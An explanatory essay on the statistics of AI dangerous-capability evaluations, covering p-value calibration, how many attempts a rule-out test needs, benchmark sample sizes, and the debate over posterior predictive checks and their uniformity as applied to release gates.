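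A p-value near 0.05 is weaker evidence against a point null than most people think. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) show in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* that, for small p, the odds of the null against the alternative are at least −e × p × ln(p) if the two were equally likely beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives odds of at least 0.407, so the probability that the null is true is at least 0.289. For a p-value of 0.01, that probability is at least 0.11. The paper also reports a simulation of a long series of drug tests in which half the drugs do almost nothing. Among drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% are useless, and typically close to half are.

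This conversion is only for precise null hypotheses, so applying it to a rule-out test would be a mistake. For the result of 2 successes in 50, it would turn the p-value of 0.112 into a probability of at least 0.40 that the model has reached the threshold. A flat prior gives 0.104, and even the pessimistic Beta(2, 8) prior gives only 0.146. James Berger later acknowledged that p-values and posterior probabilities are often similar for one-sided hypotheses and that the disagreement is mainly about precise ones.

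Bickel (2021), in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Defended and Calibrated by Bayesian Model Checking*, objects that a lower bound on the null's probability is little use to someone who wants to reject the null. If the probability is at least 0.289, it could also be 0.9. Bickel instead derives an upper bound by considering only Bayesian models that were tolerably good at predicting a p-value as low as the one observed. If we start from even odds and discard models that gave such a p-value a chance of 5% or less, we need a p-value of 0.005 to bring the null's probability below 5%.

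Bickel's bound uses only the fact that the p-value was at or below some level, so it discards the exact value. Sellke and colleagues call replacing "p = 0.049" with "p is below 0.05" an "egregious mistake", because most p-values below 0.05 are stronger evidence than 0.049 is. Bickel thinks the loss of information is worth it when nobody has a prior they trust. I doubt the difference would change many decisions when the p-value is far below the level, but Sellke and colleagues have the better argument when it is just below.

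Casella and Berger thought the problem was the question being tested. They wrote that few experimenters want to conclude that "there is a difference", and that experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better. They also argued that putting half the prior on a single point biases the test in favour of the null, even though it looks even-handed. Developers are in a similar position, because a capability threshold is about whether a model helps a lot, not whether its effect is exactly zero. A null hypothesis such as "the model raises the success rate by at least ten percentage points" would be more relevant, and it is one-sided.

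That doesn't remove the problem completely. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox also appears without an exact spike, when one hypothesis merely concentrates its prior more tightly around zero than the other. And a prior with a spike is sometimes reasonable for a dangerous capability. An evaluator might think there is a 50% chance that a model can't do a task at all, so that its true rate is zero, and otherwise have a flat prior. If the model then fails ten times in a row, the rule-out p-value for a 10% threshold is 0.35, which is far too high to clear the model. But the evaluator's crossing probability drops from 0.45 to about 0.03.

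This evaluator may well be right, but the conclusion is fragile. If the model succeeds on the eleventh attempt, it can do the task, so the spike disappears and the crossing probability rises to about 0.66. With a flat prior, it would have risen from 0.31 to the same 0.66. I would be reluctant to release a model based on a probability that a single success could multiply by more than twenty.

### How many attempts a clearance needs

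At the 5% significance level, the smallest test that can clear a model at a 10% threshold has 29 attempts, all failures. The chance of 29 straight failures at a true rate of 10% is 0.9^29, or 0.047, while 28 failures would give 0.052. For other thresholds, the rule of three gives an approximation. If a model fails all n attempts, its true rate is below about 3/n at the 5% level, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^−3, or about 0.05. Fifty straight failures put the rate below about 6%, and 300 put it below about 1%.

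Twenty-nine attempts are enough to clear a model that never succeeds, but a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 29 only 56% of the time. That 56% is the test's power, the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when the null is false. For a rule-out test, power is the chance that the test clears a model below the threshold. With 50 attempts and one success allowed, the power for a 2% model rises to 74%.

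Models closer to the threshold need far more attempts. For a model with a true success rate of 5% to have about an 80% chance of being cleared, the test needs around 180 attempts, with up to 11 successes allowed. For a true rate of 8%, it needs about 1,300. If each attempt is a simulated cyberattack lasting several hours, 1,300 attempts may be impractical, and the developer should probably just apply the safeguards.

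In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used the same one-sided test, in which the evaluator tries to show that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They derived exact tests and power curves for a given number of attempts, and an early-stopping method that can reduce the number of attempts by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. They applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

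An underpowered evaluation can reach the right conclusion, since the model may really lack the capability, but a dangerous model would have had a good chance of producing the same result. For example, AISI reported ten attempts for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If a model fails all ten attempts, the developer can exclude true success rates above about 26%, which is enough if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 10%.

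Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. A developer that tests five dangerous capabilities at the 5% level has up to five chances to make a false clearance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each one at the 1% level. At a 10% threshold, this requires a modest amount of extra testing, raising the minimum for each capability from 29 straight failures to 44.

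The numbers get much worse when the threshold is a rare event. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who can run a thousand independent attempts at a task has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a model with a given true rate of harmful outputs would produce none during testing. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor that may benefit from doubts about existing tests, but the arithmetic is elementary, as Kaur says, and anyone can check it.

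| True rate of harmful outputs | Chance of a spotless result in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to get this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

The 520 prompts make up AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If a model has no failures on them, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that it is below 0.01%. Kaur's audit covers eight test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough to test whether the rate is below 1%, but none is big enough for 0.1%. These conclusions assume that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't, because many are variations on the same template.

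Kaur argues that for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for tests that discriminate better. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed in 90% of campaigns against a dangerous model and in 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the model being acceptable. Now suppose that on a benchmark, the dangerous model produces harmful outputs 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%. The same shift would then take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output.

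I find the arithmetic persuasive, but it depends on knowing the 90% and the 10%. To estimate the 90%, the developer has to run the same campaign against a model it knows is dangerous, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports this figure. The 10% is even harder to estimate, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. It would also be easy to miscount, because an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each informed by the last, has run one campaign and not a hundred attempts.

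Running more attempts doesn't help if the evaluators are bad at getting the model to perform. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. With a 10% threshold and a few hundred independent attempts, a rule-out test on the first setup would probably have cleared the model, correctly finding that its success rate in that setup was below the threshold.

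Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't put an upper limit on it. A rule-out test does give an upper limit, but only on the success rate with the tools and prompts the evaluators used. For misuse by people, that may be enough if the evaluators are better at drawing out a model's abilities than any likely attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that evaluators currently meet the standard, and a p-value of 0.001 is no evidence that they do.

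## Checking a fitted model against replicated data: the dispute over uniformity

The rule-out p-value and the crossing probability both depend on a statistical model. For 2 successes in 50, that model treated the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. If either assumption is wrong, both numbers can be badly off even if calculated correctly. Bayesian statisticians often look for such problems with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with replicated data simulated from the fitted model. The check usually produces a p-value, and the dispute over uniformity is about how to interpret it.

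### How the check works

Suppose an AI model has succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the evaluator starts from a flat prior. The check then has five steps:

1. Fit the statistical model. Here the posterior for the true success rate is Beta(4, 8).
2. Draw one success rate at random from the posterior, for example 41%.
3. Simulate ten new attempts at that rate. These are the replicated data, and they might contain five successes.
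4. Compare the test statistic in the replicated data with its observed value. If the statistic is the number of successes and "extreme" means few, five is less extreme than three.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and record the proportion of simulations that are at least as extreme as the real data, which here means three successes or fewer.

The proportion settles at about 0.56, the posterior predictive p-value already given for this result.

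Some test statistics can't reveal a poor fit. With a flat prior, the number of successes in ten attempts can't give a p-value below 0.52, even if the AI model fails every time, so this check would never reveal a problem. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the manual for a popular statistics program, lists means, standard deviations and quantiles among the things to compare. Like the count, a mean is often a poor choice because most statistical models have a parameter that adjusts to fit it. A more useful statistic measures something the statistical model can't adjust to, such as whether successes cluster on particular tasks.

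### The origins of the check

Rubin (1984) argued in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* that a Bayesian should do more than specify one model and apply Bayes's theorem to it. A Bayesian's tools should also include calculations of what would happen in repeated data. Rubin wrote that if a model is appropriate, then in a replication "we would expect to see something similar to what we saw this time".

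Rubin also described the posterior as the result of a simulation. We draw a very large number of success rates from the prior, simulate a dataset from each, and discard every dataset that doesn't match the real one. If the real data are three successes in ten attempts and the prior is flat, about one simulated dataset in eleven will match. The success rates that produced the matching datasets form the posterior, and the check simulates a new dataset from each of them.

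Meng (1994), in *Posterior Predictive p-Values*, showed that a posterior predictive p-value is an average of ordinary p-values. If there are 3 successes in 10 trials, the ordinary p-value is the chance of 3 or fewer successes, which is 0.17 if the true rate is 50%, 0.65 if it is 30% and 0.99 if it is 10%. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by the posterior, gives 0.56.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, applied the idea to the fit of whole models. They were motivated by a brain scan that sorted about 6 million gamma-ray counts into 22,464 bins. If the model of the scanner had been right, a standard measure of misfit should have been below about 23,000. It was about 30,000, so something was clearly wrong. If a better model had brought it down to 22,000 or 20,000, the fit would have been harder to judge.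 The model was fitting a whole image in which no point could have a negative value, and no textbook formula gives the misfit to expect in that case. It can be estimated instead by simulating replicated data.

They also analysed deaths at each age from 35 to 64 among people with life insurance. Their model assumed that death rates rise with age at an increasing pace, and two measures of misfit gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.063. A graph was more informative than either number, because it showed that the replicated data mostly had more deaths at the older ages than the real data. The insurer had probably turned away older people in poor health. The authors recommend graphs wherever feasible.

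### Why the values cluster near one half

If the evaluator knew the true parameters and the statistical model were true, the p-value would be uniformly distributed, except that counts are discrete. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the parameters from the same data. If the data are unusually low, the estimates are too low. The replicated data then also come out low, and the real result looks ordinary. Unusually high data have the same effect in reverse, so p-values that would have been close to 0 or 1 move towards the middle.

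The simplest case is a single measurement with a bell-shaped error and a flat prior on the true value. The fitted model is centred on the measurement, so a new measurement is equally likely to fall above or below the original. The posterior predictive p-value is therefore 0.5, whatever the original measurement was.

The clustering is weaker for some statistics than for others. Gelman notes that it disappears if the data determine the parameters very precisely, or if the distribution of the test statistic doesn't depend on them. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is, meets the second condition when only the average is unknown, because adding the same amount to every number leaves the set equally lopsided.

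### Up to twice the stated error rate

Posterior predictive checks are usually conservative, meaning that they reject a true model less often than their stated rate. They can also reject a true model too often, but Meng proved that a check with a cut-off of 0.05 does so at most 10% of the time. This rate is an average over the prior, so it describes a long series of problems in which the parameters are drawn from the prior.

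The factor of two comes from the averaging. Let U be the p-value that someone who knew the true parameters would calculate. U is uniform, and the posterior predictive p-value is the average of U given the data. Suppose this average is 0.05 or less in a share h of all datasets. Across those datasets, U must also average 0.05 or less. But because U is uniform, its lowest values in a share h of cases run from 0 to h and average h/2, so U can't average less than h/2 across those datasets. Therefore h/2 is at most 0.05, and h is at most 10%.

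Meng found that the error rate was often slightly below the stated one. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2015), in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, showed that the worst case can nevertheless happen. In one of their examples, a particle moves along a straight track and then around a loop, clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. Say the straight part is 0.9 metres long and the loop 0.1 metres, and the particle is equally likely to travel any distance up to 1 metre. An observer sees where it stops but not which way it went, and tests whether it travelled surprisingly far.

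Suppose the particle stops 0.02 metres clockwise from the start of the loop. If it went clockwise, it travelled 0.92 metres, and the p-value is 0.08. If it went anticlockwise, it travelled 0.98 metres, and the p-value is 0.02. The two directions are equally likely, so the posterior predictive p-value is their average, 0.05. This average is the same for every point on the loop. The particle stops on the loop 10% of the time, so a 5% test rejects this true model 10% of the time.

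Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson also proved, more generally, that posterior predictive p-values average one half and are never more spread out than uniform, in the sense of the convex order. Conversely, any distribution that meets this condition is the distribution of some posterior predictive p-value. The definition of the check therefore does not determine its error rate, which can be anywhere from zero to twice the stated level.

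Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson's practical example is a test for intruders on a computer network, which looks for traffic through a port that is unusual for the application that sent it, when that application is unknown. The test can produce too many false rejections if some ports are rare for every application, their order of rarity differs between applications, and the data don't show which application sent the traffic. They add that with everyday models the p-values still seem very conservative. Doubling the p-value guards against the worst case, but it makes a test that already rarely rejects do so even less often.

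### The case for uniformity

Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) argue against the posterior predictive p-value in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, the paper that prompted Gelman's remark that "you cannot have both". They build on work from 2000 by Bayarri and Berger, and by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura. Bayarri and Berger objected mainly to an apparent "double use" of the data, first to fit the model and then to test it.

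The life-insurance data show how much this can matter. At age 63, only 6 of 693 people died, fewer than the trend suggested. In a published comment on Gelman and colleagues, David Draper fitted a similar model without the data for that age and used it to predict the number of deaths. The most likely number under that model was 27 times as probable as the actual 6. When Draper included age 63 in the fit, the ratio fell to about 9, because the model had partly adapted to the low count.

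Using the data twice also reduces a check's power to detect a false model. Bayarri and Castellanos used simulated grouped data to check a model in which the true group averages follow a bell curve, with the largest observed group average as the test statistic. In one dataset the five observed averages were 0.01, 0.64, 1.56, 1.98 and 6.96, and the group with the highest average came from a different distribution than the others. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.41. Their preferred alternative, the partial posterior predictive p-value, uses a fit that excludes the information in the test statistic, and it was 0.01.

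They then simulated 1,000 datasets from each of three false models. The table shows how often each check gave a value of 0.05 or less with ten groups.

| True distribution of the group averages | Posterior predictive, same groups | Approximate check with new groups | Partial posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Under 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Gumbel (a skewed curve) | Under 1% | 7% | 31% |
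| Log-normal | Under 1% | 6% | 42% |

The ordinary posterior predictive check almost never detected the problem, and more data doesn't necessarily help. In simulations where the model was true, the check's p-values were still far from uniform with 200 groups. According to Bayarri and Castellanos, Robins and colleagues proved that the check can remain conservative even as the amount of data grows without limit.

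A uniform p-value also means the same thing in every problem. A value of 0.05 means that a true model would do this badly one time in twenty. A posterior predictive p-value of 0.4 might come from a good model or from a check that could hardly have produced any other value. Bayarri and Castellanos write that measures without a common interpretation are "simply not very useful". They add that some popular corrections for multiple testing assume uniform p-values.

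Two other commentators on the 1996 paper, Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman, had already encountered this difficulty. To show what a bad fit looks like, Gelman and colleagues had fitted a deliberately inadequate model to data on the temperaments of 93 infants, and two versions of the check gave p-values of 0.024 and 0.058. Kass and Wasserman were very surprised that a clearly inadequate model would get 0.058, and asked whether readers should use the conventional levels at all. Gelman and colleagues held that the two values measure different aspects of misfit and that it doesn't matter if they fall on opposite sides of 5%. That is fine for the analyst, but a reader who sees only the 0.058 cannot tell that it came from a clearly inadequate model.

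Bayarri and Castellanos accept that a small posterior predictive p-value counts against a model. Meng's bound supports this if the value is still small after doubling.

### The reply: a valid forecast

Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, replied that he and they want different things from a check. He wants to know where the model and the data differ, and whether the differences matter. He assumes from the start that his models are false, so he has no use for a rule that detects false models, especially one that must reject a true model 5% of the time.

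One of his examples is a model of elections. In the real data, 12.6% of the elections switched from one party to the other, while in 95% of the replicated datasets the figure was between 13.0% and 14.3%. The model clearly didn't fit, but a difference of about one percentage point had no practical significance. Rubin, who also commented on the 1996 paper, made a similar point about weather forecasts. A model might be excellent at forecasting seven days ahead and hopeless at sixty, but you don't need to discard it if you only want the seven-day forecast.

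Gelman also argues that posterior predictive p-values are already calibrated in the way a weather forecast can be. If the models were true and we repeated many studies, the predicted events would happen at the stated rates. This doesn't contradict the critics. With one measurement and a flat prior, the p-value is always 0.5, which is a correct forecast because a second measurement exceeds the first half the time. But a check that always gives 0.5 can never reject the model.

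"Calibrated" has two meanings in this dispute. Gelman's critics call a p-value calibrated if a true model gets a value below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, while Gelman uses the word to mean that events with a stated probability of 40% happen 40% of the time. A developer that describes a posterior predictive p-value as calibrated should say which meaning it intends, because most readers will assume the first.

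Gelman objected more specifically that the check in the simulations kept the same groups and simulated new observations from each. Because the assumption under test was that the groups themselves follow a bell curve, he would have simulated new groups. He pointed out that another method Bayarri and Castellanos tried comes very close to doing this, and that they recommended it over the ordinary check.

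This is a good objection, but it explains only part of the result. Simulating new groups raised the detection rate from almost zero to 6% or 7%, while the partial posterior predictive p-value detected the false models in 20% to 42% of datasets. At least in these simulations, most of the lost power had another cause, and double use of the data is the obvious candidate.

The choice of what to hold fixed across replications can matter as much as the choice of test statistic. In his comment, Rubin gives the example of a researcher who keeps collecting data until a test statistic passes 2.5, and stops at 2.51. That value is about what one would expect if the replications follow the same stopping rule, but it looks extreme if they assume the sample size was fixed in advance. Similarly, an evaluator who stops testing an AI model after a certain number of successes would have to include that rule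 in the replications.

### The exchange with Greenland

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, often defends Bayesian methods, but in the email exchange that Gelman published in 2014 he sides with the critics. He wants a test that rejects true models no more often than it is supposed to and rejects false ones as often as possible. He considers it irrelevant whether the p-value is also a valid posterior probability.

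Gelman replies that "this is not a problem that interests me". He writes that in hundreds of applied problems he has never aimed to reject false models as often as possible while rejecting true ones 5% of the time.

They also argue about whether the p-value uses the data twice. Greenland says it plainly does, once to build the predictive distribution and once to choose the point where the tail begins. Gelman answers that a conditional probability uses the data once, and that by Greenland's standard the expression y² uses y twice. This disagreement is mostly about words. Greenland treats double use only as a sign that the p-value needs recalibrating before anyone uses it as a test, and Gelman doesn't dispute that its distribution is far from uniform.

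Towards the end, Greenland proposes a compromise in which analysts who report a posterior predictive p-value also report either a recalibrated version or a direct comparison of the prior with the data. Gelman agrees that it is a good idea to look at several kinds of replication but won't say analysts should do it, because the right check depends on what the model is for. He also notes that some flat priors make a prior check impossible. A prior that is flat over all numbers has this problem because nobody can simulate from it, but a flat prior on a success rate does not.

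Greenland's proposal seems right for published evaluations. An analyst working alone can choose the check that suits the purpose, as Gelman recommends, but a developer publishing a report can't know all of its readers' purposes. Reporting a second number would take very little extra work.

### An observation of 500

Gelman (2013) gives two examples in which the posterior predictive p-value is almost always close to 0.5. He thinks this is fine in one and a serious problem in the other.

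In the first example, an analyst makes a single measurement with a standard error of 1. The prior for the true value, meant to be vague, is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The measurement is 500.

The data are so much more precise than the prior that the prior barely affects the posterior. The posterior mean is 500 × 10,000/10,001, or about 499.95. A replicated measurement varies around this mean with a standard deviation of about 1.41, which includes both the uncertainty about the true value and a new measurement error. The real measurement is 0.05 above the mean, or 0.035 standard deviations, so the chance that a replicated one exceeds it is 0.486.

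A u-value for the same measurement compares it with what the prior and the model together predicted before the analyst saw any data. That prediction has a standard deviation of about 100, so 500 is five standard deviations from its mean, and the u-value is about 3 in 10 million.

Gelman prefers 0.486. Under the fitted model, the true value is close to 500, which is a sound conclusion from a measurement of 500. The width of the prior strongly affects the u-value but hardly affects this conclusion. The table shows what happens when the prior gets narrower or wider.

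| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean | Posterior predictive p-value | u-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 499.80 | 0.44 | About 10^−23 |
| 100 | 499.95 | 0.486 | 3 in 10 million |
| 500 | 500.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 500.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Greenland draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. If he saw a result five standard deviations from what he expected, he would suspect that someone had recorded the data wrongly by orders of magnitude, or that his whole understanding of the problem was mistaken. He would want to know about the discrepancy before combining the prior with the data, and a p-value of 0.486 does not reveal it. Gelman's conclusion that the true value is near 500 also assumes that the measurement is sound, which Greenland would doubt.

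For a capability evaluation, Greenland's reaction seems better. Suppose a developer's earlier AI models all scored within about 100 points of zero on some test, and a new one scores 500. The new model may be far more capable, or the grading software may be broken. A u-value of 3 in 10 million would prompt someone to check the software, which might take an afternoon. But the u-value only works as a warning if the prior describes what the developer expected. If the developer had given the prior a standard deviation of 5,000 because it looked safely vague, the u-value would be 0.46, which would give no one a reason to check.

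### Ten real observations and 990 simulated ones

Gelman thinks the posterior predictive p-value fails in his second example. The model is a bell curve for 1,000 observations, 990 of which are missing. To test the skewness of all 1,000, the analyst has to fill in the missing values from the fitted model.

In each round of the check, the analyst draws a value for the average from the posterior, uses it to simulate the 990 missing values, and adds them to the 10 real ones. The analyst then simulates a new set of 1,000 values and compares the skewness of the two sets. Since 99% of the first set came from the same fitted model as the second, their skewness is nearly always similar.

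For example, suppose the ten real observations have a skewness of 1.5. Fewer than one in a hundred samples of ten from a bell curve would be that skewed to the right. But the ten observations are only 1% of the completed set of 1,000 values, so they raise its skewness by about 0.015. The skewness of 1,000 values from a bell curve varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the posterior predictive p-value is around 0.45, even though the ten real observations are clear evidence against a bell curve.

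The p-value is still a correct forecast. If the model is true, a new set of 1,000 values will have about the same skewness as the present set, most of which is simulated. Gelman concedes that this is "not so relevant for practical evaluation of model fit". A recalibrated p-value works because it accounts for the noise from the simulated values. Testing only the ten real observations would also work. He recommends avoiding test statistics that depend on missing or unobserved quantities unless the amount of filled-in information is very small.

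Evaluators could make the same mistake with attempts that crashed or nobody could grade. If they filled in those outcomes from the fitted model and then checked the model against the completed data, they would partly be comparing the model with itself.

### What the defence doesn't cover

Gelman's 2013 paper is about whether a fitted model's predictions are consistent with the data. He explicitly sets aside statistical power and the probability that a model or hypothesis is true. A developer therefore can't cite the paper to justify using a posterior predictive p-value as the error rate for a gate or the crossing probability in a report.

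Power matters again if a developer uses the check to support its other numbers, for example by reporting that the statistical model behind a rule-out test passed a posterior predictive check with a value of 0.5. This is reassuring only if the check would probably have given a much smaller value had the model been wrong. In the simulations by Bayarri and Castellanos, it would not have. Gelman and colleagues themselves wrote, about a model with a p-value of 0.74, that the result gave no information about whether the model was correct.

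In his comment on the 1996 paper, Bruce Hill considers whether to launch a space shuttle, a decision much like whether to release an AI model. He supposes that the launch is safe only if some parameter is close to a target value. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the posterior probability that the parameter is close enough is nearly 1. If large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the posterior is too spread out for anyone to be sure. Hill would not launch unless the data strongly supported the bell curve. He thinks a posterior predictive p-value is useful here only as a preliminary diagnostic, because it is calculated without considering the other model.

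A developer could be in the same position. Suppose its crossing probability is 2% if the attempts are independent and 15% if they are not, and it clears any AI model with a probability below 5%. The developer couldn't use a posterior predictive p-value of 0.5 for the independent model to choose between these probabilities. It would need either a check that could distinguish the two statistical models or enough new data to bring both probabilities below 5%.

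## Making the check uniform, worked on a capability evaluation

Statisticians have proposed several ways to make the p-value from a posterior predictive check uniform. For a capability threshold, it matters a great deal whether the p-value is uniform at the threshold itself or only on average over a range of true success rates.

### Nine successes in fifty attempts

Suppose the threshold is again 10% and the developer runs 50 attempts, but this time the AI model succeeds nine times. The developer's gate triggers safeguards when the p-value is below 0.05, and results with more successes now count as more extreme.

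The ordinary rule-in test uses the worst case under its null hypothesis, a rate just under 10%. At that rate, the chance of eight or fewer successes is 0.942, so the p-value for nine successes is 0.058. The gate doesn't trip, because that still takes ten successes.

Suppose the developer instead uses a posterior predictive p-value and lets the statistical model fit any success rate from 0 to 100%. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 42), and the chance that 50 new attempts would produce nine or more successes is 0.58. The calculation doesn't use the threshold, so the result would be the same for a threshold of 1% or 90%. Even 50 successes in 50 attempts would give 0.505, so a gate that requires a p-value below 5% would never trip.

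The developer can include the threshold in the statistical model by restricting it to rates below 10%, with a flat prior over that range. The posterior then concentrates near 10%, because nine successes are more than expected at any of the permitted rates. The chance of nine or more successes is 0.058 at a rate of 10%, 0.033 at 9%, 0.017 at 8% and 0.003 at 6%. Averaged over the posterior, this chance is 0.031, which is the restricted model's posterior predictive p-value and is low enough to trip the gate.

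The crossing probability uses the unrestricted model again. With a flat prior, it equals the chance of at most 9 successes in 51 attempts at a 10% success rate, which is 0.97. The prior that puts half its weight on each side of the threshold gives about 0.95. The ordinary rule-in test would therefore leave safeguards off for a model that has very probably crossed the threshold.

### Too many false alarms from a conservative check

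Posterior predictive p-values have a reputation for rejecting true models too rarely, and on average the restricted check does so. Its 5% gate trips at nine or more successes, since eight would give a p-value of 0.067. If we drew true rates at random from the flat prior below 10%, the gate would trip only 0.9% of the time. But for a model whose true rate is just under the 10% threshold, it trips 5.8% of the time, more than the stated 5%.

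The average is low because it includes many true rates at which nine successes almost never happen. At a true rate of 5%, for example, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Including these low rates in the average doesn't make false alarms less frequent for a model whose true rate is 9.9%.

This result doesn't depend on the number nine. The restricted p-value averages the ordinary p-values for all rates below 10%, and each of those is smaller than the worst-case p-value, which is the ordinary one at 10%. The restricted p-value is therefore always smaller than the worst-case one, so a gate that uses it must trip at least as often.

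For a score with a bell-shaped error and a prior that is flat below the threshold, the restricted p-value is exactly half the ordinary one. Under the posterior, the ordinary p-values are spread evenly between zero and the worst-case value, so their average is half the worst case. A 5% gate on the restricted p-value would therefore raise false alarms 10% of the time for a model just below the threshold. With counts the relation is only approximate, but the restricted p-value of 0.031 is close to half the ordinary value of 0.058.

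Meng's proof that the error rate is at most twice the stated level does not guarantee that limit here, because it concerns the average over the prior.

### Three senses of "uniform"

Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, distinguish several standards for p-values. The strictest requires a p-value to be uniform at every parameter value under the null, so a gate that used it would have the same false-alarm rate whatever the true parameters were. They note that exact uniformity is impossible in most problems.

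A p-value can also be uniform on average over the prior. If we repeatedly drew a true rate from the prior and simulated an evaluation at that rate, 5% of the p-values would fall below 0.05. Bayarri and Berger accept that this could satisfy someone whose prior expresses real beliefs. Relying on this average is harder to defend when the analyst chose the prior for convenience.

Finally, a p-value can become uniform at each parameter value as the data grow. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, argue that Bayesians should require at least this, since with enough data the prior should no longer matter. They regard the uniform scale itself as a convention, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. Readers still need to know which scale a p-value is on before they use it to make a decision, just as they need to know whether a temperature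 of 30 degrees is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Uniformity at every value guarantees uniformity on average over any prior, but uniformity on average over one prior does not guarantee it at every value. For a gate, the error rate near the threshold matters most, because that is where a model below the threshold is hardest to distinguish from one that has crossed it.

### Double simulation

The most direct remedy treats the posterior predictive p-value as just another test statistic and works out how often a true model would produce a value so low. Hjort and colleagues do this by simulation:

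1. Calculate the posterior predictive p-value for the real data.
2. Draw parameters from the prior and simulate a whole dataset from them.
3. Fit the statistical model to the simulated dataset and calculate its posterior predictive p-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Report the proportion of simulated p-values that are no larger than the real one.

This proportion is uniform on average over the prior, apart from discreteness, but every simulated dataset needs its own fit and its own set of replications. In one example, Hjort and colleagues used 2,000 simulated datasets with 2,000 replications each, or four million replicated datasets.

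The correction can be large. Hjort and colleagues used two statistical models, one with twelve parameters and one with two, to reanalyse records of ringed and recaptured birds. The posterior predictive p-values were 0.075 for the larger model and 0.060 for the smaller, so the larger one seemed to fit slightly better. After recalibration the values were 0.002 and 0.022, which reversed the order. The 0.002 is imprecise because it comes from one simulated value out of 500, but 0.075 was clearly a very unusual result for the larger model.

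The recalibrated p-value for nine successes in 50 can be calculated without simulation. More successes always give a lower posterior predictive p-value, so a simulated value is at least as low as the real one exactly when the simulated count is nine or more. Under the restricted model's flat prior, the probability of such a count is 0.0087. Recalibration makes the evidence against the null look much stronger, and a 5% gate is now triggered at seven successes instead of nine.

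The table shows how often each gate would trip.

| True success rate | Ordinary rule-in test (10 or more) | Restricted check (9 or more) | Restricted check after double simulation (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 7% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 9% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16% |
| Just under 10% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 23% |
| Average over the flat prior below 10% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
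| 20% (above the threshold) | 56% | 69% | 90% |

The recalibrated gate has an average false-alarm rate of 4.7%, as close to 5% as whole numbers of successes allow. But for a model just under the threshold, the rate is 23%. A developer might reasonably accept the extra false alarms because the gate is much better at catching a model with a true success rate of 20%. But the developer shouldn't report a 5% false-alarm rate without saying that it is an average.

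More attempts make the problem worse. For a model with a true rate just under 10%, the recalibrated gate would raise a false alarm about 46% of the time with 500 attempts and about 87% of the time with 5,000. In a very large evaluation, the observed rate is almost equal to the true rate, so the gate trips for nearly every model in the top 5% of the prior (true rates above 9.5%) and almost no others. The false-alarm rate averaged over the prior stays at 5% regardless of the number of attempts.

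Recalibration doesn't fix the unrestricted check either. Under a flat prior from 0 to 100%, all 51 possible counts are equally likely, and 42 of them are nine or more, so the recalibrated value is 42/51, or 0.82. Regardless of the threshold, a 5% gate could now trip only with 49 or 50 successes.

### The answer still depends on the prior

Suppose other developers also restrict the true rate to below 10% but use different priors within that range. The table shows what each would report for nine successes in 50.

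| Prior for the true rate | Posterior predictive p-value | After double simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 5% | 0.0004 | 0.00009 |
| Flat from 0 to 10% | 0.031 | 0.0087 |
| Flat from 8% to 10% | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Entirely at 10% | 0.058 | 0.058 |

In this example, the posterior predictive p-value is the average of the ordinary p-values over the posterior, and the recalibrated value is their average over the prior. Narrowing the prior from 0–10% to 8–10% barely changes the posterior, because it was already concentrated near 10%. But it removes most of the rates at which nine successes would be very unlikely, so the recalibrated value rises fourfold. If the prior puts all its weight on 10%, both values equal the ordinary p-value.

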